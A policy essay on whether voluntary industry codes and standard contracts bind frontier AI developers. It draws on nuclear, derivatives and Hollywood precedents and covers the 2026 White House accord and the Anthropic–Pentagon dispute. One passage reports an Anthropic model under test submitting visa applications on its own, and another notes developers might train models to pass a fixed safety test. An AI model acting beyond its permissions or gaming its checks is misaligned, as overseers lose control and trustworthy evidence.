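American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects its members' plants with teams that include experienced staff on loan from other plants. The teams apply standards that are broader and stricter than the legal minimum, according to *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, a report by the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress.

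INPO gives each nuclear plant a numerical grade. In a presentation at Stanford, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed reasons for its success, including blunt language, follow-up visits, pressure from other companies, and the effect of the grades on insurance rates. A plant manager might dismiss a bad grade as one inspector's opinion, but the chief executive also attends the debriefing and sees how the grade affects the insurance bill.

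Members also have a financial interest in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner must contribute. If the excess were $10 billion, split equally across 100 reactors, owners would owe $100 million per reactor. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power and is scathing about its federal regulator, argues that this shared liability led the companies to create INPO without any legislation. He adds that it is nearly impossible for a plant to get insurance unless it belongs to INPO.

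INPO also benefits from the threat of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant down. INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a member to the NRC, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whom King and Lenox cite, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Rees also noted that the industry had few companies and that government regulation limited competition between them. A utility therefore gave up little advantage by teaching another how to run a reactor safely.

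The evidence for INPO is less rigorous than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. In comparing nuclear power with finance, Wolak and Taylor credit INPO with close monitoring and strong incentives, but treat it as one of several reasons for the nuclear sector's relative success in managing risk. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, and the commission's co-chairman wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

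INPO also keeps its grades confidential. This probably makes plant staff more candid, and it does less harm because insurers and the NRC can act on what they learn. A confidential audit of an AI developer would reassure the public much less if nobody outside the company had the power to act on it.

### What AI developers have promised

Since 2023 frontier developers have made collective promises in five main settings.

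| Code | Who joined | Main promises | Deadline | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | Test models before release, protect them from theft, report their limits | None | None |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Six members | Share safety research and warnings | None | None in public |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies in the end | Publish a safety framework; stop if risks cannot be kept acceptable | February 2025 for the framework | None |
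| Testing framework under the US executive order, 2026 | Open to developers of the most capable models | Give the government early access | Before wider release | Federal testers |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | December 2026 and January 2027 | An auditor each company hires |

Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, none of the five has a statute behind it.

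### The White House commitments and their scores

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises in July 2023. The Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023) described the purpose as making products safe before release. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Some of the eight promises were fairly definite, such as letting outsiders report security flaws or developing a way to mark AI-generated content. Others were very broad, such as using AI to "help address society's greatest challenges", in the words of Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

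Two years later, Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The average score was a little over 50 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13 per cent.

Companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average score was 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies got zero, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. A company may guard its weights well and say nothing, partly because describing its defences could help an attacker. But the public then cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, the same problem King and Lenox found among chemical companies.

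Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments as well as the companies. The wording was often vague, and the White House set up no way to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public.

The six highest scorers, all with at least 60 per cent, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum days after the first White House announcement, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members develop common safety practices, and in 2025 they agreed to warn one another about threats and weaknesses in their models. It is unclear whether membership raised their scores. The forum admits only developers of frontier models that can show a commitment to safety, and large companies have more staff to write the reports on which the scores depend. The forum may have attracted companies that were already good at disclosure, unlike Responsible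 Care, which attracted companies that polluted more than others of their type.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The first 16 included Zhipu AI from China and Mistral from France, so the code reached beyond the American companies that had made agreements with the White House. Each signatory promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining how it would identify severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

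Outsiders could easily check whether companies kept their promise to publish frameworks. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, counted twelve published frameworks in a December 2025 study. Some of the companies that hadn't published one may not have been training frontier models, but they had promised little more than a document in the Seoul text. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, and produced it in August. Campaigners noticed the missed deadline, but nobody penalized the company.

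Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety information about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Both sides could defend their reading because the Seoul text did not say how soon after a release a company had to publish.

The frameworks themselves scored poorly. SaferAI graded the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on the risk the company would accept and did not specify which capabilities would make it pause development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control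 of AI, also published grades that December. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall mark, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control systems more capable than people.

SaferAI's ratings measure the quality of companies' promises, whereas Wang and colleagues' White House scores measure whether companies kept them. A company could score well on keeping its promises because it had promised very little.

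### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a firmer promise than most. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. Anthropic made this pledge unilaterally, but it became a template for the Seoul text.

The policy did affect Anthropic's conduct. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and filters than any of its earlier models, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. The policy required these measures, and Anthropic took them at some cost, but they did not stop it from releasing the model.

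In February 2026 Anthropic removed the unilateral commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that some of the strongest protections would require action by the whole industry or by governments. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought every developer should do. It also added regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic said it would consider delaying a model if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

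Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, had seen a draft and found the change understandable but worrying, because it suggested that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also feared that without a fixed threshold, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

Kaplan's argument has some merit. If one careful developer stops and four others continue, the public may lose that developer's safety research and gain little delay. But competitors existed in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters only when someone else is willing to go on. Anthropic withdrew its promise before any model had required it to pause, as the sceptics would have predicted. A code that applied to all the leading developers might survive where a unilateral promise did not, which is part of the case for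 a joint slowdown.

### Voluntary testing by the government

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up voluntary government testing of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

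Federal testers are better placed than a researcher reading company websites because they can examine a model directly, but the public cannot see what the companies have agreed to. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finalised the framework in August and had still not released it on 10 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the White House meeting that month. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. A start-up cannot easily prepare for a test if only its larger rivals have seen the rules.

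Participation would also be weak evidence that the order had changed any company's conduct. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models to the Commerce Department's testing centre before the order, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed new testing agreements only a month before the order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

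OpenAI responded to Trump's executive order by asking for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI already submits its models, so mandatory testing would mainly burden less willing competitors.

### The White House accord

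On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a further accord. The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

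Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly drafted the text, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had been among the six highest scorers on the 2023 commitments. Nvidia, which signed, was not among them.

The accord at first had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors may also hesitate to criticise a client. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but in the United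 States a public board inspects their work and investors can sue them.

A government body does watch over the accord. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by senior officials, took up its first case in October, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The task force told companies to report and fix such behaviour immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports its leaders' warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the task force's first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The NRC could back its warnings by closing a reactor, but the task force has announced no comparable power over a model.

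### When a broken promise is deception

A federal statute bans deceptive business practices, which lets the Federal Trade Commission pursue a company that advertises a promise and breaks it. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

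Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, and then releases one that no outside expert has tested. The commission could call the advertisement false. If the developer had said only that it "aims to" use outside experts, the case would be much harder. The commission would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A hospital choosing a system for patient records might well rely on a safety code, but most chatbot users have probably never heard of one.

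The commission has used this power against broken privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then allowing others to see it. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its future conduct, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. A first offence under this law often leads only to an order, and large penalties come if the company offends again. The law may therefore do little to deter a developer that expects a single early release to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

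The commission has also brought deception cases about AI products, including one against DoNotPay over its advertising claims about what its "robot lawyer" could do. It does not appear to have charged any frontier developer with deception for breaking a safety code.

Vague wording can make it hard to tell whether a company has kept a code. Duball describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to test its models' security before release, but it did not specify how much testing was enough. A class action over the breach relies on a Californian law against unauthorised access to computers rather than on that promise.

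A company can also avoid a deception claim by changing a policy before violating it. Anthropic announced its new policy publicly, so a customer who signed up afterwards could hardly claim to have relied on the old one. Deception law punishes companies for misdescribing their conduct but doesn't stop them from making weaker promises.

Political will is another obstacle. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission. However, the commission's chair, Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord, so he should know if a company misses its deadlines. State attorneys general can bring similar claims under their own consumer laws.

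### Which promises companies keep

Developers have mostly kept promises to publish information or allow outside testing of a model, though some were late and several Seoul signatories published no framework. Outsiders can see these actions, and they cost a large company little. There is much less evidence on whether developers keep promises that are expensive and hard for outsiders to check, such as protecting model weights. Anthropic's promise to stop would have cost the most, but it ended before anyone could test it.

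Even costly restraint does not prove that a code works. In April 2026, two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software flaws. A company may hold back a product because it fears liability, wants to protect its reputation or believes the product is dangerous, whether or not it has signed a code.

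Researchers could separate these influences by copying King and Lenox's design, using the same measure for signatories and non-signatories before and after the code. Suppose the share of models that outsiders test before release rises from 40 to 70 per cent among signatories, and from 20 to 45 per cent among other developers. The signatories have improved by 30 percentage points, but the others have improved by 25 without signing, so the code can account for at most 5 points. With so few frontier developers, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Companies that have promised nothing also have little reason to supply the necessary data voluntarily.

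Internal records could provide more direct evidence. If an auditor found a fault, the board committee discussed it, and the company then delayed a scheduled release, the dates would show that the accord affected a decision. The six companies have not promised to publish their auditors' findings. Unless they do, the public will be able to check in January whether each company has hired an auditor, but not whether it acted on the findings.

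## Do standard contracts bind where codes do not?

A developer that breaks a contract, unlike one that breaks an industry code, faces a party that can sue, end the deal or stop paying. That party usually has money at stake and often notices the breach first. But a contract imposes duties only on those who sign it. A developer and a hospital can agree on how to test the hospital's chatbot, and can even let patients enforce the agreement, but they cannot make a rival developer run the same tests. Voting clauses in government bonds, which let a majority of lenders bind the rest, are only a partial exception because every lender accepted the clause by buying the bond.

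### The contract behind the derivatives market

An airline worried about rising fuel prices can make a deal with a bank in which the bank pays the airline if prices rise and the airline pays the bank if they fall. Deals like this are called derivatives. Parties who negotiate a derivative directly with each other usually use the master agreement of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which published the first version in 1987 and the current one in 2002.

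The contract has up to four parts. The master agreement is a printed form that the parties do not edit. They use a schedule to record changes to the form and choices such as whether English or New York law applies. A short confirmation gives the amounts and dates of each trade, and many parties also add an annex on collateral. A confirmation overrides the schedule, and the schedule overrides the form, so a lawyer who knows the form needs to read only the pages that differ from it.

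The form treats all the trades between two parties as one contract, which matters most when one of them fails. Suppose a bank owes a fund $50 million on one trade, the fund owes the bank $40 million on another, and the bank goes bankrupt with enough money to pay its creditors 40 cents on the dollar. If the trades were separate, the fund would pay $40 million and get back $20 million, a net payment of $20 million. Under the master agreement, it sets one debt against the other, claims the remaining $10 million and receives $4 million. Many countries have passed laws requiring bankruptcy courts to respect this netting, so even this successful private contract depends partly on legislation.

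The form also defines default narrowly. A party that misses a payment has one business day after notice to make it. If it doesn't, the other party can end every trade between them and claim a single sum. The other party can also withhold its own payments while the default lasts. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, a New York bankruptcy judge ruled against a company that had withheld payments for months without ending its trade. The English Court of Appeal, however, later allowed parties to withhold payments for as long as the default continued. ISDA drafted an optional amendment to limit how long a party can do this.

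### How a protocol changes thousands of contracts

Amending a standard contract would normally take a separate negotiation between every pair of parties that had signed it. If n firms all trade with one another, that means n(n − 1)/2 amendments, or 153 for 18 firms and 79,800 for 400. ISDA avoids this by publishing a protocol, a single text that each firm can adopt by sending a letter of adherence. The text then amends that firm's contracts with every other firm that has sent a letter, so 400 letters can replace up to 79,800 separate amendments.

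ISDA used this method to deal with failing banks. A fund that trades with a troubled bank wants to end its trades before anyone else does, but if thousands of parties do so at once, they can make the bank collapse and spread its losses. Several countries therefore passed laws that briefly suspend the right to terminate while officials find a buyer or move the trades elsewhere. Markets Media's *ISDA Launches Resolution Stay Jurisdictional Modular Protocol* (2016) explained that it was uncertain whether such a suspension would hold when another country's law governed the trade. The parties could remove that doubt by accepting the suspension in their contracts.

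The first protocol was voluntary and opened in 2014 with 18 major banks as signatories (ISDA 2014). Pension funds, hedge funds and other investors hesitated because they owed duties to their own clients and would give up a valuable right for nothing in return (JD Supra, *Orderly Unwinding*). ISDA acknowledged in its *Resolution Protocol* that this was why only 18 institutions signed in the first phase. It expected national regulators to write rules that would bring in the rest. A broader version replaced the protocol in November 2015 and opened with 21 banks (ISDA 2015).

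American regulators then required the largest banks to put the suspension into their contracts, with a first deadline of 1 January 2019. ISDA wrote another protocol to match the rules and charged $500 per adherence (Mondaq's *ISDA Opens U.S. Stay Protocol for Adherence* (2018)). The rules applied to the banks, but a fund that refused to change its contracts could no longer make new trades with them. By November 2024 the 2015 protocol alone had 400 adhering parties.

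The rules may not explain all of the growth, since a count on launch day will always be lower than one taken nine years later. But investors had objected openly, and they gave in only when refusing meant losing access to the largest banks. Even the first 18 banks signed after close work with the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. The master agreement spread without such pressure because it saved all its users money. Frontier safety duties are more like the suspension, since each developer would give up something valuable and most of the benefit would go to others.

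### What the Hollywood unions won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA got AI terms from the film studios by striking in 2023, the writers for 148 days and the actors for 118.

Under the writers' agreement, text from an AI system does not count as a writer's work, so a studio cannot use an AI draft to reduce the credit or pay of the person who rewrites it. A studio cannot require a writer to use AI, and it must tell the writer if any material it provides came from AI. The two sides did not settle whether studios could use scripts to train models, but the guild kept the ability to challenge such training (DLA Piper, 2023).

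The actors' terms focus on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness. A studio needs the performer's consent, and its request must describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms. If the studio makes a replica during a job and uses it to create new scenes, it generally pays the performer for the days they would have worked. A studio that wants to replace a human actor with a wholly synthetic one must notify the union and bargain with it.

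The writers' new agreement runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and keeps the 2023 protections. According to WGA (2026), it also requires studios to notify the guild in writing if they license scripts, or productions based on them, for training commercial generative AI. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but this clause does not entitle writers to a share of the money or let them block the licence. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the summary of the agreement "fairly light" on AI.

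Enforcement is stronger than under any of the AI industry codes. If a studio breaks the agreement, the guild can bring a claim before an arbitrator, who can order the studio to pay. Federal courts enforce such awards and seldom reconsider the merits. Writers therefore do not have to sue a company that may hire them again. The 2026 agreement appointed five arbitrators in Los Angeles, to replace four who had left the panel, and five in New York. It also funds joint audits with the other Hollywood guilds, but these check residuals (payments for the reuse of a film or programme), not the use of AI. A producer who privately asks a chatbot to rewrite a scene may still go unnoticed.

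The agreements also leave out the companies that build the models. A developer that copied scripts from the internet has no agreement with the guild, so writers must rely on copyright law. Studios accepted terms because they could not make most of their films and programmes without writers and actors. The unions lack that leverage over a developer that already has a copy of the scripts.

### Terms attached to models and websites

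Some developers let anyone download their models but attach conditions to the licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires a company to get separate permission if it had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, and an accompanying policy prohibits uses such as weapons development. The OpenRAIL licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion requires users to pass its restrictions on to anyone who receives the model from them.

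Such conditions are hard to enforce because a downloaded model runs on the user's own machines. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta said this violated its terms, but it had no way to switch off the copy. Developers may also struggle in court because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. If it does not, the developer has to show that the user agreed to a contract. Users who object to the conditions can often choose another model, such as DeepSeek's R1, whose MIT licence does not restrict use.

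Website owners face a similar problem with crawlers, the programs that copy pages for search engines and AI developers. Since 1994 owners have been able to use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers may visit which pages, but a crawler can ignore it. Wolters Kluwer adds that the file only lets owners exclude a developer or let that developer use the work without payment.

TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging crawlers, found that the share of AI crawler requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits from concern about crawlers, and its figures cover only the websites it monitors, but they could also be too low because some crawlers disguise themselves as human visitors. In 2025 researchers at Duke University found that crawlers for AI search services rarely checked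 robots.txt at all, and that crawlers in general obeyed it less often as its instructions became stricter. Companies seem to treat industry codes in much the same way, complying more often when the codes require little.

Publishers and web companies launched Really Simple Licensing in September 2025 to let website owners set a price for AI use of their pages. The owner adds a link in robots.txt to a machine-readable file of terms, such as a fee per crawler visit or a payment each time a model uses the page in an answer. A non-profit collective can negotiate for many owners at once, like a collecting society. No leading AI developer had agreed to pay when the system launched.

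A posted price is an offer, and it becomes a contract only if the developer accepts it. American courts usually want evidence that a visitor knew of a website's terms and agreed to them. Even then, a claim may fail, as in 2024, when a federal judge in California dismissed X's contract claims against the scraping company Bright Data largely because they conflicted with copyright law. In December 2025 a judge in New York rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's argument that OpenAI had bypassed a technical barrier by ignoring robots.txt, which he compared to a "keep off the grass" sign. Copyright owners in the European Union are better placed, because a valid reservation of rights there removes a developer's right to copy the work under the text-and-data-mining exception.

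Owners everywhere can also back the terms with a technical barrier. Companies such as Fastly, which deliver web pages for publishers, can refuse to serve a crawler that has no licence. The developer then has to pay, disguise its crawler or do without the page.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US defense department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested whether a developer could hold a powerful customer to its terms. The department had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under a policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this "a purely contractual limit" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).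 Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, or change or shut down a model after delivering it.

These terms caused no trouble at first. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. But that autumn it asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do with surveillance data and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

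On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or consider using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He added that many other suppliers had never raised these concerns. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) and the talks around it, Amodei stressed that Anthropic supported military use of its models, but he refused to drop the two bans. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning, a senior official sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

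Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it, and that one of the statutes, which covers the risk of sabotage by an "adversary", did not apply. She also stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

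On 25 September a divided D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under the second statute, which refers to "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version. It also disagreed with Lin about the motive, writing that "the nub of this dispute was contractual" (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). On this reading, the department had punished Anthropic for refusing to accept a term, and the First Amendment does not protect that refusal.

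Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the statute at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor openly enforcing its terms. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn the law into a way of coercing suppliers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

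The department's position has a serious argument behind it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, says a military that depends on a supplier's technology faces uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Congress had not banned the two uses in the terms Anthropic wanted, so the contract would have let a private company set a limit that elected officials had not. That argument supports buying from another supplier, but it does much less to justify barring defense contractors from buying Anthropic's products for non-military work, as Hegseth's announcement did.

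No court had to decide whether the department had broken the contract, because the two sides disputed what the next contract should allow. Anthropic kept its terms only by losing the department as a customer. Neither ruling obliges the department to use Claude. The department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers by June, according to MeriTalk (2026), and planned to finish by the end of September.

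One of those other suppliers was OpenAI, which accepted an "all lawful purposes" clause. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the company will enforce its own limits, including one on mass domestic surveillance, by keeping its models in the cloud and running safety filters that it can update. *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, argues that this protects better than a usage policy alone. OpenAI may be right about detection, since it can watch for violations and Anthropic could not. But its contract gives it a weaker basis for objecting to a use that is lawful but harmful. The arrangement also gives OpenAI more technical control over a working system than Anthropic had, although the department cited fear of such control as one reason for excluding Anthropic.

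A standard contract might have changed the outcome. If all the leading developers had put the same two bans in their contracts, Hegseth could not have pointed to suppliers that had never raised the issue. The department could still have invoked the Defense Production Act, and a joint refusal to sell would have raised antitrust questions.

### A protocol for frontier safety

Frontier developers have few contracts with one another that a protocol could amend, but most rent computing power from cloud providers. Developers and providers could each send a letter adopting the same safety terms, which would then become part of every contract between them. The table compares the ISDA clauses with possible equivalents.

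| Clause | Derivatives contract | Possible safety protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Pay the amount due on each trade | Have a named outsider test each covered model before release; stop if the risk exceeds an agreed limit |
| Evidence | Payment records | The tester's signed report and a right to inspect training records |
| Default | Missed payment, bankruptcy | Release without a report; failure to stop at the limit |
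| Time to repair | One business day after notice of a missed payment | Ten days for a late report, none for an unsafe release |
| Remedy | End all trades and claim one sum | Suspend computing power; forfeit a deposit |
| Disputes | Usually courts in New York or England | Arbitrators with technical advisers |
| Leaving | Existing trades continue | A year's notice, with duties continuing for existing models |

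The weakest clause would be the duty to stop when risk exceeds the limit. Everyone can agree on whether a payment or a test report has arrived, but experts can disagree about whether the same results show that a model is too dangerous. Anthropic gave this difficulty as one reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. Suppose each developer deposits $500 million, which it loses if arbitrators find a breach. They would do so 90 per cent of the time if a report were missing, but only 20 per cent of the time if the dispute were about risk. The expected loss is then $450 million for skipping the report and $100 million for exceeding the limit. A developer that could earn $300 million by releasing early would commission the report but release the model even if it exceeded the limit.

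The protocol could use a more mechanical limit, such as a score on a particular test, but developers might then train their models to pass that test. Or it could let the outside tester decide, which would make the choice of tester the most important term in the contract.

The deposit may also be unenforceable, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a payment that punishes a breach instead of roughly estimating the loss. A cloud provider loses little when its customer releases an untested model, and it would lose income by suspending that customer. Some providers also own shares in the developers they serve. An insurer would have a better reason to enforce the terms, since it would pay for an accident.

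Software could help with the simpler duties. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems to a legally responsible person and checking contract terms at the moment a system acts. A cloud provider's software could use the same idea to block a release until the tester's report arrived. It would help much less in deciding whether the risk was acceptable. The paper also lists participants outside the framework as one of the proposal's limits.

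### How to tell whether a contract changed anything

Suno moved to a new model after settling with Warner, but this is only weak evidence that the contract changed Suno's conduct. Lawsuits from Universal, Sony and GEMA also gave the company reasons to stop using the old training data.

An experiment could separate the effect of website terms from that of technical barriers. Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,500 similar websites to three equal groups. One group keeps its existing robots.txt file, another adds licence terms, and the third adds the same terms and blocks crawlers without a licence. If unlicensed visits fall by 5 per cent in the group with terms alone and by 80 per cent in the group that also blocks crawlers, blocking accounts for most of the reduction. Licence payments would show whether developers had agreed to buy access or gone elsewhere.

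In Hollywood, the guild could compare the notices it receives with the training licences that studios and developers announce. If a notice were missing, the guild could take a claim to arbitration, and the award would show what a breach costs. The guild could also publish how often discussions led to payments for writers, which would test whether a right to discussion helps writers who have no right to refuse.

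The best evidence that a standard contract binds a frontier developer would be a default notice from a cloud provider or insurer, followed by a delay to a release the developer had already scheduled. The notice would have to concern a duty that the developer had a financial reason to neglect. If providers always waived such breaches for their largest customers, the contract would be little stronger than a code.

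## How can an agreement reach those who refuse to join?

Members can enforce a contract only against companies that signed it. How much that matters depends on why an outsider stayed out. Some rights holders are holding out for more money, as Lucent did when it kept its patents out of the MPEG-2 pool, and would join at the right price. Some competitors profit from other companies' restraint. If five developers delay a model, a sixth can win their customers. A foreign company or an anonymous user with a downloaded model may be beyond the reach of any court the members could use.

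Many people outside an agreement never refused to join it. An out-of-print book's author may be dead, for example, and the heirs may not know that they own the copyright. Some legal devices for extending an agreement bind owners like these but let anyone who objects leave, while others bind objectors too.

### Extended collective licences

Nordic legislators introduced extended collective licences in the early 1960s so that broadcasters could use works without tracing every copyright owner. A statute extends a collecting society's licence to owners who never joined the society, and in some countries a ministry must also approve the society. As Wolters Kluwer explains, Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows these licences where getting permission from each owner is "typically onerous and impractical". The directive protects owners outside the society by requiring it to treat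 them like its members, publicise the licence and let them withdraw easily at any time.

On 8 December 2025 the Danish Ministry of Culture approved such a licence for AI for the first time, for a society called Tekst & Node. Foged (2026) explains in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining* that the licence covers literary works in AI tools for internal use. Primary schools can use the works for teaching, and companies can use them in their own AI tools. A company could, for example, load trade-journal articles into an assistant that only its staff use. The licence does not let a developer train a model for sale to the public.

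A Danish owner who wants to keep a work out of these tools may have to opt out twice. Reserving the work removes it from the text-and-data-mining exception, but the extended licence makes it available again for payment.

| What the owner does | What a licensed school or company may do | What the owner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Mine the work under the exception | Nothing |
| Reserves the work from mining | Use it on the licence's terms | A share of the fees |
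| Reserves it and opts out of the licence | Use it only with the owner's permission | Whatever the two sides negotiate |

An owner who forgets to opt out of the licence therefore loses much less than one who forgets to reserve the work. An owner who wants a higher price can still leave, so the licence does little to prevent that kind of holdout. It is more useful for filling the gaps that silent owners leave in a society's catalogue.

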